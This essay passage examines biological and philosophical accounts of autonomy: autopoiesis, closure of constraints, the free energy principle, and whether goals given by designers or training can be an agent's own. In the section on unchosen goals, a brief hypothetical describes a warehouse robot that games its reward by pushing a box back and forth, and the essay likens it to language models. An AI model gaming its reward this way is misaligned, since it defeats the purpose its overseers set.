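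They also do not show that output generally comes before input. A male house fly chasing a female copies her turns about 30 milliseconds later, and models that convert input into output reproduce these chases very well. Brembs accepts that animals need efficient responses as well as spontaneous actions, and that evolution has had to balance them. The two are closely linked in the nervous system. *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision* cites a neuron that is active both when a fly turns spontaneously and when it turns to escape an approaching object. Once an animal is moving, action and feedback form a loop, so which comes first depends mostly on the point in the loop at which the observer starts watching.

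### A considered refusal

The philosopher Etienne Vermeersch replied to Heisenberg in a letter to *Nature*, *Free will* (2009). He imagines a teacher who tells three schoolgirls to believe Pythagoras's theorem because it is correct. The first girl likes mathematics and checks the proof before she agrees. The second accepts the theorem at once because the teacher said so. The third refuses, perhaps because of a random event in her brain. Vermeersch thinks only the first girl decides autonomously, because her abilities and interests determine her answer. The third girl's answer is the only unpredictable one, but she did not determine it.

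This reply is a little unfair to Heisenberg. He required behaviour to be adaptive as well as self-initiated, and Brembs describes a two-stage process in which chance helps generate options and the animal's reasons and desires then select among them. On that account, a refusal that bypassed selection would not be free either. The neuroscientist Randolf Menzel gave Science News a more modest version, in which an insect's brain produces options spontaneously and then chooses among them automatically.

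An autonomous act can have an outside cue. Suppose a man asks his neighbour if he can borrow her car. She thinks about how he drives and says no. His request determined the timing and subject of her decision, but her answer came from what she knows and cares about. If he were a careful driver, or if she cared less about the car, she would have answered differently. In Brembs's terms, she did the selecting, even though he supplied the occasion and one of the options.

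Spontaneity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for self-governance. If an animal keeps changing its behaviour while its surroundings stay the same, this is evidence that its present input does not determine what it does next. If the order of the changes also depends on the animal's past, as it did with the flies' turns, they are evidence of internal state, which places the animal higher on Boden's scale of indirectness. There is evidence that the animal is directing its own behaviour only if it then adjusts that behaviour in response to the results. An animal that sits still until prey comes within reach, then judges whether a strike is worth the effort, may govern itself better than one that never stops moving. Likewise, a software agent that stays busy when nobody has given it a task is not necessarily governing itself.

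## Organisms as systems that produce and maintain themselves

The fly could learn to avoid turns that brought heat only because some results counted as better than others. Heat is bad for the fly because enough of it would kill the fly, whereas an engineer would have to decide that heat counts as bad for a robot in the same apparatus. Biologists who trace an organism's autonomy to its self-production build their account on this difference. They call this kind of autonomy *constitutive autonomy*.

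### A cell that makes its own container

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self" and "making", for the organisation they thought all living things share. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which in turn keep regenerating the network and mark the system off as a unit in the space where it exists.

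The standard example is a single cell, which *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) simplifies to three processes. The cell's metabolism makes enzymes and the materials for a membrane. The membrane encloses the metabolism, whose molecules would otherwise drift away. The membrane also lets the cell regulate what enters and leaves, and the nutrients it takes in keep the metabolism and the membrane going. If any of the three processes stops for long, so do the others. A car factory also contains a network of production processes, but they make cars, and other firms have to build and repair the factory.

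Maturana and Varela's definition covers only systems that make their own physical parts. In a 1979 book, Varela widened it to apply the idea of autonomy to other systems. He called a system *organisationally closed* if its processes depend on one another for their own generation and together make the system a recognisable unit. Froese and colleagues point out that this is essentially autopoiesis without the requirement of physical production. A nervous system is a candidate, because its activity produces movement, which produces new sensations that cause further activity. Moreno and colleagues think this generality is a drawback, because if the same circular description fits a metabolism and a brain, it cannot explain how the autonomy of one differs from that of the other.

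A closed network can still depend on things outside it. Van Es and Kirchhoff find a closed network by drawing an arrow from each process to every process it enables and looking for a loop. In a plant, sunlight enables photosynthesis, but nothing in the plant keeps the sun shining, so sunlight is outside the loop. The shade under the plant is also outside the loop if it doesn't enable any of the plant's processes.

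If closure means only that processes form a loop, it is too common to distinguish organisms. The water cycle has it, since water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain, and flows back to the sea in rivers.

### Three constraints that maintain one another

*Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) criticises the theory of autopoiesis for not explaining how biological closure differs from circles like this. Its own account borrows from two earlier theorists. Robert Rosen distinguished the material that a process transforms from whatever brings about the transformation, and argued that an organism itself produces everything of the second kind. Stuart Kauffman observed that energy does useful work only when something channels its release. In a steam engine, the cylinder channels the expanding steam, but the engine does not build the cylinder,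 whereas a cell uses some of its work to build the structures that channel its energy.

Montévil and Mossio call such structures constraints and define them exactly. Take a process that turns A into B. Something else, C, is a *constraint* on that process at time scale τ if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The process goes differently under the influence of C than it does without C.
2. The process leaves unchanged, over the time τ, the aspects of C that make this difference.

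An enzyme meets both conditions. It speeds up a reaction, and although it changes briefly while bound to the reacting molecule, it returns to its original form when the reaction is complete. The reacting molecule fails the second condition because the reaction uses it up. Blood vessels also meet both conditions, since they direct the flow of oxygen and don't change in the time the blood takes to complete its circuit. The time scale matters because enzymes and blood vessels do change over longer periods.

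Constraints wear out and have to be replaced. Constraint A *depends* on constraint B if B constrains a process that produces A or the features A needs to do its job. Enzymes depend on ribosomes, for example, because ribosomes assemble enzymes without being used up. A set of constraints has *closure* if each member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it.

*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) illustrates closure with three constraints that channel three processes, whose work rebuilds the same three constraints. An imaginary cell can make this more concrete. Its enzyme speeds up a reaction that produces new membrane. The membrane holds certain molecules together long enough for them to form pores. The pores let in the raw material from which new enzyme forms. Call the amounts of enzyme, membrane and pores E, M and P. Suppose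 that each starts at 100, that a tenth of each breaks down every hour, and that the amount of each rebuilt is proportional to the constraint it depends on:

M(t+1) = 0.9M(t) + 0.1E(t)

P(t+1) = 0.9P(t) + 0.1M(t)

E(t+1) = 0.9E(t) + 0.1P(t)

Each hour every constraint loses 10 and gains 10, so all three remain at 100. Mathematicians call this state a fixed point, and *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) notes that the main accounts of closure all take this form. Now suppose a poison stops new pores from forming but has no other direct effect.

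| Hours after the poison | Pores | Enzyme | Membrane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 73.6 | 93.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 11.2 |

The enzyme and the membrane also disappear, although the poison did not act on them directly. The parts of a car, by contrast, do not build one another, so worn-out tyres make it undrivable but leave its engine block intact.

### Countering a drift towards breakdown

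The imaginary cell maintains itself but cannot recover from damage. If an accident destroys half its enzyme, the loop continues, but all three amounts settle at about 83. After a second such accident, they settle at about 69. If the membrane bursts below 75, the second accident kills the cell, and nothing in the cell responds to the danger.

A weakened cell is still fully autopoietic as Maturana and Varela defined the term, so their definition does not capture what is wrong with the cell after the first accident. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity* in 2005. An adaptive system can distinguish changes that move it towards the limits of its survival from changes that move it away, and it acts to counter the dangerous ones before it reaches those limits.

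The imaginary cell becomes adaptive if it has a mechanism that responds to the amount of membrane. When the membrane falls below 95, the mechanism raises the rate of rebuilding from 0.1 to 0.15 in all three equations. If every amount has settled at 83.3, each grows by 5% an hour, to 87.5, 91.9 and 96.5, when the mechanism switches off. With this mechanism, the cell would survive the second accident.

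Real cells face similar dangers. Water tends to flow into a cell whose contents are more concentrated than its surroundings, and enough water would burst it. Moreno and colleagues describe how a cell prevents this by using energy to pump ions across its membrane. They distinguish *constitutive* processes, which produce the system, from *interactive* ones like this pumping, which control its exchanges with the environment. The cell's metabolism builds the pump and would not last without it. On their view, autonomy requires both kinds of process.

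### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

Engineers usually judge autonomy by performance. A robot that copes flexibly and reliably with its environment has *behavioural autonomy*, regardless of who built it or what maintains it. Froese and colleagues distinguished behavioural from constitutive autonomy in 2007 because they thought each idea, taken alone, had a serious fault.

Behavioural autonomy, in its loosest sense, requires only that a system can operate unsupervised. All organisms and many artificial agents can do this, so the requirement excludes very little. Stricter versions require stability, flexibility or the ability to generate goals, usually without defining these terms. Froese and colleagues warn that the concept could end up meaningless.

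Constitutive autonomy has a more precise definition, but it excludes nearly everything people build. In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe described man-made machines as "by constitution non-autonomous", because what a machine does doesn't affect whether it exists as a unit. If constitutive autonomy is the only kind, we can learn nothing about autonomy from most research on artificial agents.

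Froese and colleagues therefore keep both the behavioural and the constitutive dimensions, which they prefer to Boden's three. They judged that by 2007 robots had advanced along the behavioural dimension, but that most research was not even attempting the constitutive one. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, take a stricter position. They compare a system that cannot regenerate itself to a train on a track, because however well it learns, it eventually meets a limit that its designer set. But they see no contradiction in artificial autonomy, provided that designers create the conditions for a system to form itself rather than specify it directly. Varela also thought that people could make autopoietic systems, at least in principle.

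Treating self-construction and self-governed behaviour as two separate dimensions makes it easier to describe a robot, but it doesn't explain why the two should be related. A tree builds itself from air, water and light, but it can't do a task such as steering a ship. The usual explanation for the link is that only a system that maintains itself has goals of its own.

### The argument from self-maintenance to goals

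Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that an organism has a built-in purpose because the effects of its activity help determine the conditions of its own existence. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, uses a similar idea to explain how an organism's activity can succeed or fail by a standard that no observer supplies. Their reasoning, extended to the claim that nothing else has goals of its own, can be set out like this:

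1. A self-maintaining system can cease to exist, because its parts run down if its activity stops.
2. What it does affects whether it continues to exist.
3. Some outcomes are therefore good for the system and others bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks of them.
4. An outcome is a system's own goal only if it is good for the system in this sense.
5. A system that does not maintain itself therefore has no goals of its own.

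The third step follows from the first two only if we also assume that continuing to exist is good for the system. Barandiaran correctly distinguishes a rock, which lasts because it is in a stable low-energy state, from an organism, which lasts only because it keeps working. This shows that an organism's activity affects its survival. But opening a window affects how long a house fire lasts, and few people would say, except figuratively, that the open window is good for the fire.

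A candle flame can go out, but it helps to keep itself burning because its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and feeds the flame. It can recover from a small puff of air as its temperature rises and the upward flow of air resumes. Moreno and colleagues still argue that it is not autonomous, because it never selects between possible actions. Closure of constraints gives another reason, since a flame does not build its wick. According to *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024), candles, tornadoes and the water cycle all close a loop of processes but not necessarily a loop of constraints. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) describes closure as the transition "from a flame to a cell".

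The argument therefore works only if "self-maintaining" means closure of constraints, not merely a tendency to persist. Even this definition may be too broad, since the philosopher Justin Garson has objected that closure of constraints applies to many simple systems that do not seem to be alive.

The theorists wrote the conditions with cells in mind, and a cell meets all of them. It rebuilds its enzymes and membrane, and it dies if it stops doing so. If the argument works for anything, a cell that swims towards food is pursuing a goal of its own.

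A virus does not meet the conditions. Outside a host, it is a package of genes in a protein shell and does nothing to repair itself. Inside a host, it relies on the cell's ribosomes to make the proteins for new viruses, and the original particle usually comes apart in the process. The argument implies that a virus has no goals, which many people would accept. But biologists say that certain proteins on its surface are *for* entering cells, because natural selection favoured viruses whose proteins did so. This suggests that self-maintenance is not the only source of purpose in biology.

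A worker honeybee maintains herself, but when she stings a mammal, her barbed sting usually stays in its skin and she soon dies. Defending the hive looks as much like a goal as anything else she does, yet the outcome is very bad for her. A defender of the argument could assign the goal to the colony instead. Workers build the comb and feed the larvae that become the next workers, so the colony plausibly rebuilds its own constraints, and a worker's death can help it survive.

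This reply is limited because it makes the colony autonomous where the bee seemed to be, and it does not extend to everyone who dies for a purpose. Antigone, for example, died defying her city rather than maintaining it. Another defender could say that evolution gave the bee her goal, but then the goal comes from what helped her relatives to reproduce, which is a different standard from her own survival. Virenque and Mossio, who favour the biological account, list the relationship between agency and evolution among the challenges it still faces in *What is Agency?* (2023).

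A robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low seems to satisfy the second premise, because its activity determines whether it can continue. But if it fails to reach the charger, it only stops. Its motors and circuits remain intact, and someone can plug it in a year later. A starved bacterium does not wait in the same way, because its enzymes and membrane decay without the work that replaces them. Di Paolo and Iizuka list self-recharging among the loose senses in which roboticists use "autonomous". On this argument, staying charged is good for whoever wants the robot to work. (Some researchers have built artificial agents that must keep internal quantities within limits, which brings them somewhat closer to the bacterium.)

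Another objection, from Barrett, is that when enactive theorists, who develop Varela's ideas, define their norms explicitly, those norms are purely negative. They rule out whatever would destroy the organism but give no basis for choosing among the many options that would not. A healthy rat could live on either sugar pellets or grain pellets for an afternoon, yet it may work harder for the sugar. Adaptivity narrows the options a little by distinguishing safer states from riskier ones, but it does not explain a preference between two safe states.

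These cases count most against the fourth premise. Self-maintenance can explain why starvation matters to a bacterium in a way that a flat battery does not matter to a robot. But no one has shown that only self-maintenance can make a goal a system's own, and the bee and the rat both suggest that other things can too.

### Whether self-production comes in degrees

Varela thought a system was either autopoietic or not, and wrote that "there are not and cannot be intermediate systems". The philosopher Mark Bickhard instead called a system autonomous if it actively contributes to its own persistence, which it can do in different ways and to different degrees. Collier (2002), in *What is Autonomy?*, also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. He objects that the theory of autopoiesis treats autonomous systems as closed to information, whereas real ones use information from their surroundings to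 modify themselves.

Both sides can be right about the imaginary cell. Without pores, the enzyme would still produce membrane, but nothing would renew the enzyme, so the system would be a chain rather than a loop. Adding the pores closes the loop in one step, as Varela's view requires. But the loop can contain more or less of what the system needs. One cell might build every enzyme it uses, while a parasite takes some of them from its host. Froese and colleagues cite a similar proposal by Barandiaran and Moreno, in which a self-organising system generates at least one constraint on itself, as a candle flame does with its updraught, and an autonomous system generates an increasing number.

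Establishing that a real system is closed is also hard, because dependence between its parts can't be observed directly. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats closure as a hypothesis to test. A researcher would separate candidate constraints from the faster processes they act on, draw a graph of which constraints produce or repair which others, and then disturb them one at a time. These tests need demanding controls. For example, a drug meant to block one enzyme might also damage the membrane directly or drain the cell's energy, so a later loss of membrane would not prove that the membrane depended on that enzyme. The proposed result is a profile of evidence rather than a yes or no. It covers how much each constraint matters, how far the system regenerates it, how the system depends on its surroundings, and how robust the whole system is.

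### Protocells

Intermediate systems are a practical question for chemists who study the origin of life. No cell could have appeared complete, so simpler systems must have come first. *Protocells* are models of these systems, usually small bubbles of fatty molecules with chemical reactions inside. Froese and colleagues report that laboratories have tried to make chemical versions of autopoiesis since the early 1990s.

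Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, argues that most protocell research has started from a different idea of life. These researchers look for molecules that can copy themselves and evolve, and use the membrane mainly as a bag to hold them. He thinks this approach overlooks the hardest part, which is getting the membrane, the metabolism and the genetic material to work together, as they must in a living cell. If researchers developed each one separately and combined them at the end, the result would probably not function.

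His own models concern an early stage, when reactions took place inside a bubble but could not yet make its membrane. They suggest that water could have linked the reactions. When reactions change the number of dissolved molecules inside, water flows in or out and changes the bubble's volume. If the volume doubles, every concentration halves, and a reaction that needs two molecules to meet runs at a quarter of its former rate per unit of volume. One reaction can therefore speed up or slow down another even if they share no chemicals, an effect Shirt-Ediss calls *osmotic coupling*.

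The membrane of such a bubble affects its chemistry, which in turn affects its volume, but the bubble has no closure because nothing inside it replaces the membrane. Shirt-Ediss described the remaining gap between protocells and a minimal living cell as huge, and expected evolution to account for only part of it. If he is right, the artefacts closest to constitutive autonomy in 2016, which were chemical mixtures rather than robots, were still well short of it.

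### Telling an organism from a pebble

Some neuroscientists hope to describe self-maintenance with a more general theory, Karl Friston's *free energy principle*. It divides any lasting thing from its surroundings with a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that carries all the influence between inside and outside, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. A cell's blanket might consist of the receptors through which the world affects the cell and the pumps and other parts through which the cell affects the world.

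A thing that lasts must spend most of its time in a limited range of states, and the influences on it must also stay within a limited range. The *surprise* of an influence s is

surprise(s) = −ln p(s)

where p(s) is its probability for that kind of thing. If a fish spends 99% of its time in water, being in water has a surprise of 0.01 and being out of it has a surprise of 4.6. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate directly, so the theory uses *free energy*, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise. Keeping free energy low therefore keeps surprise low. On this account, any system that persists behaves as if it were inferring what lies outside it and acting to avoid the unexpected.

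Van Es and Kirchhoff ask what prevents the same description from fitting a pebble, which, by the mathematics alone, also minimises its free energy. A pebble has an inside, made of minerals, and a surface through which heat and pressure reach it. It also affects its surroundings, for example by releasing heat or diverting water, and it stays within a narrow range of states for a very long time.

Friston and a colleague had anticipated this problem in 2007, arguing that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its environment while far from equilibrium, whereas a stone is largely at equilibrium. This is partly right, but van Es and Kirchhoff note that a stone exchanges energy too. Another suggested difference is that an organism's internal states vary much more than a pebble's. But if a whole shingle beach counts as one system, its internal states also vary enormously, and a large enough beach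 might match a bacterium. Variability therefore separates organisms from stones only by degree, and van Es and Kirchhoff want a difference in kind.

They find one by adding organisational closure and *precariousness*, the tendency of each process to stop without the others. They list four processes that shape a pebble: the river's flow, the presence of other stones, the pebble's movement, and the wear it suffers. The flow moves the pebble, which wears down as it rubs against other stones. Neither the pebble's movement nor its wear keeps the river flowing or the other stones in place, so the four processes don't form a loop.

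This correctly separates the pebble from the cell, though the list is slightly odd. These four processes mostly wear the pebble away, so they were never likely to maintain it. The bonds between its minerals hold it together and need no upkeep, which is the contrast Barandiaran drew between rocks and organisms. Either way, closure distinguishes the pebble from the cell. The free energy principle may be compatible with closure, and van Es and Kirchhoff try to express closure in its terms, but the principle alone does not distinguish organisms from other things.

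### What metabolism leaves undecided

Even when an organism clearly produces itself, this may explain little about its behaviour. Two rats with equally healthy metabolisms can press different levers, and the chemistry that renews their livers does not determine which. Barandiaran's explanation is that metabolic reactions are too slow to control the fast movements of a large body, so animals evolved nervous systems, whose activity is partly independent of metabolism. Metabolism builds and fuels the neurons but does not determine what they do from moment to moment.

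He sees this as a division of labour. The body has to keep certain quantities, such as blood sugar, within limits. The nervous system receives signals about these quantities and adjusts the animal's behaviour until they improve. So metabolism sets the standard by which the nervous system controls behaviour. This fits the behaviour of the rats that stopped working for sugar after it had made them ill. It also places most of the control in the nervous system, which an engineer might imitate without copying the metabolism.

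Researchers disagree about how much such an imitation would lose. Froese and colleagues describe a common method that assumes limits on survival and models how an agent behaves within them. Randall Beer, who uses this method, concedes that separating behaviour from self-maintenance is somewhat artificial, because the two are closely linked in animals. Di Paolo and Iizuka think that closure might also occur at higher levels, in patterns of behaviour or social interaction that sustain themselves. If so, an artificial system could be autonomous in their demanding sense without making its own body, though they say their own robot models fall far short of this.

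Organisms also pursue ends that no single cell's survival explains. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe experiments on newts, whose kidney tubules normally have eight to ten cells around a central channel. Extra copies of the genome made the cells larger, so fewer were needed to build a tubule of the usual form. When the cells were enormous, a single one bent around itself to make the channel. Reaching the same outcome by different means resembles goal-directed behaviour, and the tubule serves the newt rather than any particular cell.

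Pezzulo and Levin infer that living things have goals at many scales, from molecular networks to whole animals and groups. But they define goals so broadly that even the set point of a simple regulating system counts as a small one. A thermostat set to 20 degrees would have a goal by this definition, even though a person chose the temperature. Their examples therefore cannot show whether a system must produce itself to have goals of its own.

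## Whether goals from a designer, training or evolution can be an agent's own

Many people think that every machine, like a thermostat, gets its goals from someone else, however cleverly it pursues them. Haselager (2005), in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, traced a misunderstanding between roboticists and philosophers to this issue. Roboticists usually call an agent autonomous if it can operate unsupervised, handling unpredictable events without help from a designer or operator. Many philosophers also require it to choose its own goals, but a robot's goals come from its programmers and designers.

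The resulting objection to artificial autonomy is short:

1. A system governs itself only if it has goals of its own.
2. An artefact's goals come from its makers.
3. So no artefact governs itself.

The conclusion follows only if a goal that someone else supplied cannot be one's own, which is doubtful as a general rule. A girl whose grandmother taught her to love chess may want to win as much as any other player, and the wish is surely hers. But the objection is stronger if the grandmother hypnotised her. To judge it, we need to know what makes a goal an agent's own. This depends on how the goal fits with the rest of the agent now, according to structural accounts, or on how the agent came to have it, according to historical ones.

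### Wanting to want something

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gave the best-known structural answer. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as eat or sleep. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. A person's *will*, in Frankfurt's terms, is the desire that actually moves them to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a *second-order volition*.

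Some second-order desires are not volitions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win, though it always loses. Frankfurt thinks this addict can truthfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, because he has sided against the craving. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which of them wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. He could not have resisted it, but Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, because he has made the desire his own.

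Sripada (2017) points out in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that neither the willing nor the unwilling addict controls what he does, but they differ in whether the act expresses who he is. If Frankfurt is right about the willing addict, a goal can be someone's own even if he cannot get rid of it. A permanently fixed goal could then still be a machine's own, unless something else ruled that out.

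An agent with no view of its goals would fail Frankfurt's test. He uses *wanton* for any agent that has desires but no second-order volitions, including all non-human animals and very young children. Wantons can still reason about how to get what they want. The rat that stopped working for sugar after it fell ill is a wanton, because the illness changed what it wanted without giving it any opinion about what it ought to want. A robot that never evaluates its goals is also a wanton, however well it plans.

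Frankfurt's account does not depend on where a desire came from. In a footnote, he supposes that someone deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction. He thinks that person and the addict may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light. By the same reasoning, a machine could own a goal that its maker installed if it had a second-order volition in favour of that goal. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, observe that whenever a philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, a roboticist can promise to build it into the next generation.

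Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, requires less of an agent than a hierarchy of desires. On his account, an agent's behaviour can be explained both by a mechanism and by reasons the agent can give. He imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it explains that its joints are rusty and its mechanic advised it to avoid water. Hooker would regard this robot as an agent even if its owner knew its program well enough to deduce everything it did.

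This is a good answer to the claim that a machine cannot govern itself because its programmers can predict it. It doesn't answer the designer objection, since the robot's explanation ends with a wish to protect its joints, and Hooker does not ask who gave it that wish. Like Kant, he also holds that unethical reasons contradict themselves, so he has to say, oddly, that a burglar who carries out a careful plan isn't exercising autonomy.

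### The regress and how Frankfurt stopped it

If a desire becomes mine because I have a second-order desire to have it, something must make the second-order desire mine too. A third-order desire could do this only if it were also mine, which would require a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt saw this problem in 1971 and replied that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and the person can properly refuse to treat the question about the next order as open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* reports that he later appealed instead to satisfaction, meaning that the person feels no restlessness about the desire or resistance to it.

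Satisfaction can stop the regress because it is the absence of a disturbance, not another desire that needs approval. But an engineer could easily produce it by giving a robot the goal of stacking boxes, a preference for having that goal, and no tendency to question either. By Frankfurt's test, the robot would own its goal more securely than most people own theirs, since people often have doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics make a similar point about people, whose judgements about their desires can be distorted by manipulation or oppression as much as the desires themselves.

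The encyclopedia also notes that "identifying with a desire" is ambiguous. If it means only acknowledging that the desire is part of oneself, an addict can identify with a craving he hates. If it means approving of the desire, then people do not own their faults, although a man's quick temper may be entirely his own even if he wishes he were calmer. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt, mentions the alternative that desires are truly part of us because of their role in our lives or their relation to our other desires. This accounts for the temper better, and it could also apply to the rat, whose taste for sugar is connected to its hunger, its memory and what it does all day. But a designer can supply a goal that fits the rest of an agent equally well, so this version does not support the objection either.

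### How the goal got there

On historical accounts, whether a goal is an agent's own depends partly on how the agent acquired it. In 1991, the American philosopher John Christman proposed that, roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while attending to that process, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. The person must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing, such as hypnosis, may be blocking their self-reflection.

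Suppose a lawyer realises at forty that she chose law because her father praised her only when she argued well. Her ambition passes Christman's test if she thinks this through clearly and doesn't mind. It fails if she is appalled and would have resisted the influence had she noticed it. Her father's influence alone doesn't decide the result, because the test depends on how she would respond to it.

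This test is hard to apply to a robot. Its makers could show it a complete record of how they gave it its goals and see whether it objected. But a robot with no standards apart from those goals would have no basis for objecting, so it would pass, as a thermostat would. This suggests that the test is informative only for agents that already have some other standards.

The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks an agent's history matters in a different way. In a story from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, which Hakli and Mäkelä quote, Ann works on philosophy twelve hours a day and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many other things more, for reasons she has considered over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. He hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann productive, and brainwashers who secretly give Beth the same values and erase any competing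 ones. Beth now loves her long days, and when she reflects on her life, she endorses it just as Ann does.

Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are psychologically alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, a purely structural account must be wrong. He explains the difference by *compulsion*. An attitude is compelled if the agent can neither get rid of it nor greatly weaken it, and did not arrange to be in that condition. An agent does not authentically hold a value that is compelled.

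The brainwashers destroyed values that Beth already had, but a new robot has no earlier values to destroy. Mele covers this case by imagining a devil who creates an agent with certain values that it can't shed. Mele counts these values as compelled, even though the devil didn't override any earlier ones.

Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers will one day build machines that are conscious, have emotions and reflect critically on their values. In their view, such machines would still lack autonomy because of where those capacities came from. Learning would not change this, because a robot needs something to learn for, such as a reward function that scores how well it is doing, and would do nothing without one. Its makers have to supply that function, and the robot seems unable to get rid of it. Its later behaviour may surprise everyone,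 but it develops from a compelled attitude. They restated the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

The comparison with Beth is the weak point. Readers pity her partly because she lost a life that she had good reasons to prefer, but a robot that never had another life has not lost one. Someone can therefore agree with Mele about Beth and still reject his judgement about the devil's creature.

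### A person designed from conception

Mele later devised a case in which nobody overwrites an agent's existing values. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), he imagines a goddess, Diana, in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. She can work out the consequences of any arrangement of atoms, and she assembles a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, thinks for himself and never meets her. When the day comes, he considers what to do and performs the act, which he fully endorses.

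Suppose that in a second universe, governed by the same laws, an identical egg forms naturally in identical surroundings. The man who grows from it has the same thoughts as Ernie and does the same thing for the same reasons. If we say that the act is really Diana's, and that Ernie is not autonomous because events before his birth guaranteed it, we must say that the second man is not autonomous either. Mele presented the case as a challenge to philosophers who think free action is possible in a deterministic universe. They can accept that Ernie acts freely, or they can try to find a difference between the two men that matters.

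For the designer objection, the case is more useful for comparing how much control makers have. Diana chose a particular act and knew that it would happen. An engineer who writes a reward function usually can't deduce what the robot will do next week, let alone in thirty years. Anyone who thinks that Ernie governs himself cannot deny that the robot does merely because somebody designed it. If Diana's foresight means that Ernie doesn't govern himself, the objection is still weaker for the robot, because its engineer foresees less.

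### Unchosen goals in people

The *parity reply* to the designer objection is that people did not choose their first goals either. Evolution gave them hunger, fear and attachment to their caregivers. Their upbringing added manners, ambitions and often a religion before they could judge them. If a goal that came from elsewhere can't be one's own, people have no goals of their own, and by the first premise they do not govern themselves. Skinner would have accepted this conclusion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that any plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults who are free of serious pathology and oppression. Anyone who agrees has to give up the assumption that an outside origin disqualifies a goal.

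One counter-reply is that heteronomy suggests a ruler with aims, and natural selection has no aims. On this view, a hungry woman is not carrying out anyone's wishes, unlike a robot vacuum cleaner, which carries out its manufacturer's.

Upbringing is a difficulty for this reply, because parents also try to shape their children's goals. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. They think he can later reject those values and become a peace activist. If intention were enough to make a goal someone else's, children with strict, purposeful parents would own fewer of their goals than neglected children do.

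Breeders deliberately selected sheepdogs for their tendency to circle and gather other animals. A wild dog that happened to be born with the same genes as one of these sheepdogs, and grew up in the same conditions, would circle sheep just as eagerly. The breeders' intention explains why there are so many dogs like the sheepdog, but it makes no difference to how either dog directs itself.

Training by reward makes this counter-reply look even weaker. Imagine that a warehouse robot gets a point whenever a box crosses a line, and that it learns to push one box back and forth. Nobody intended this. If the absence of intention is what makes our evolved goals our own, the robot owns its goal because its makers blundered, and it would have been less autonomous if they had written a better rule. (Language models also acquire much of their behaviour through training, with similar surprises.)

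A maker's intentions matter while the maker can still act on them. Someone who can still rewrite a robot's goals has a power over it that a dead breeder does not have over a dog. Hakli and Mäkelä draw a related contrast between robots and organised groups such as companies. A company acts only through its members, whose shared purpose forms the core of its values, so it always remains under their control, whereas a robot can come to act without continuous human control. On this view, a robot is heteronomous as long as somebody else can revise its goals at will, whoever first wrote them. The same would be true of a person whose captors could brainwash her whenever they liked.

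Hakli and Mäkelä answer the parity reply by accepting that outside factors may determine people's characters but arguing that the kind of determination matters, since engineering resembles brainwashing more than growing up. But they add that their argument does not require the source of compulsion to be an agent, which makes it harder for them to exempt evolution. A baby is averse to pain before it has any control over its mental life, and hardly anyone can shed that aversion later. The aversion seems to meet Mele's definition of compulsion as well as a reward function does.

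The remaining difference is that people can give up many of their other attitudes, as the mercenary did. Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether we can even imagine a robot that got bored with its factory job and now does mathematics. This is a good question to ask about any particular machine, but unlike the designer objection, it is about what the machine can do with its goals, and the answer could differ from one machine to another.

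### Whose interests the goal serves

The other counter-reply to parity is that an organism's goals serve the organism, while a robot's goals serve its owner. Eating keeps a person alive, but a robot vacuum cleaner gains nothing from a clean floor. This counter-reply draws on the view that organisms have standards of their own because they maintain themselves.

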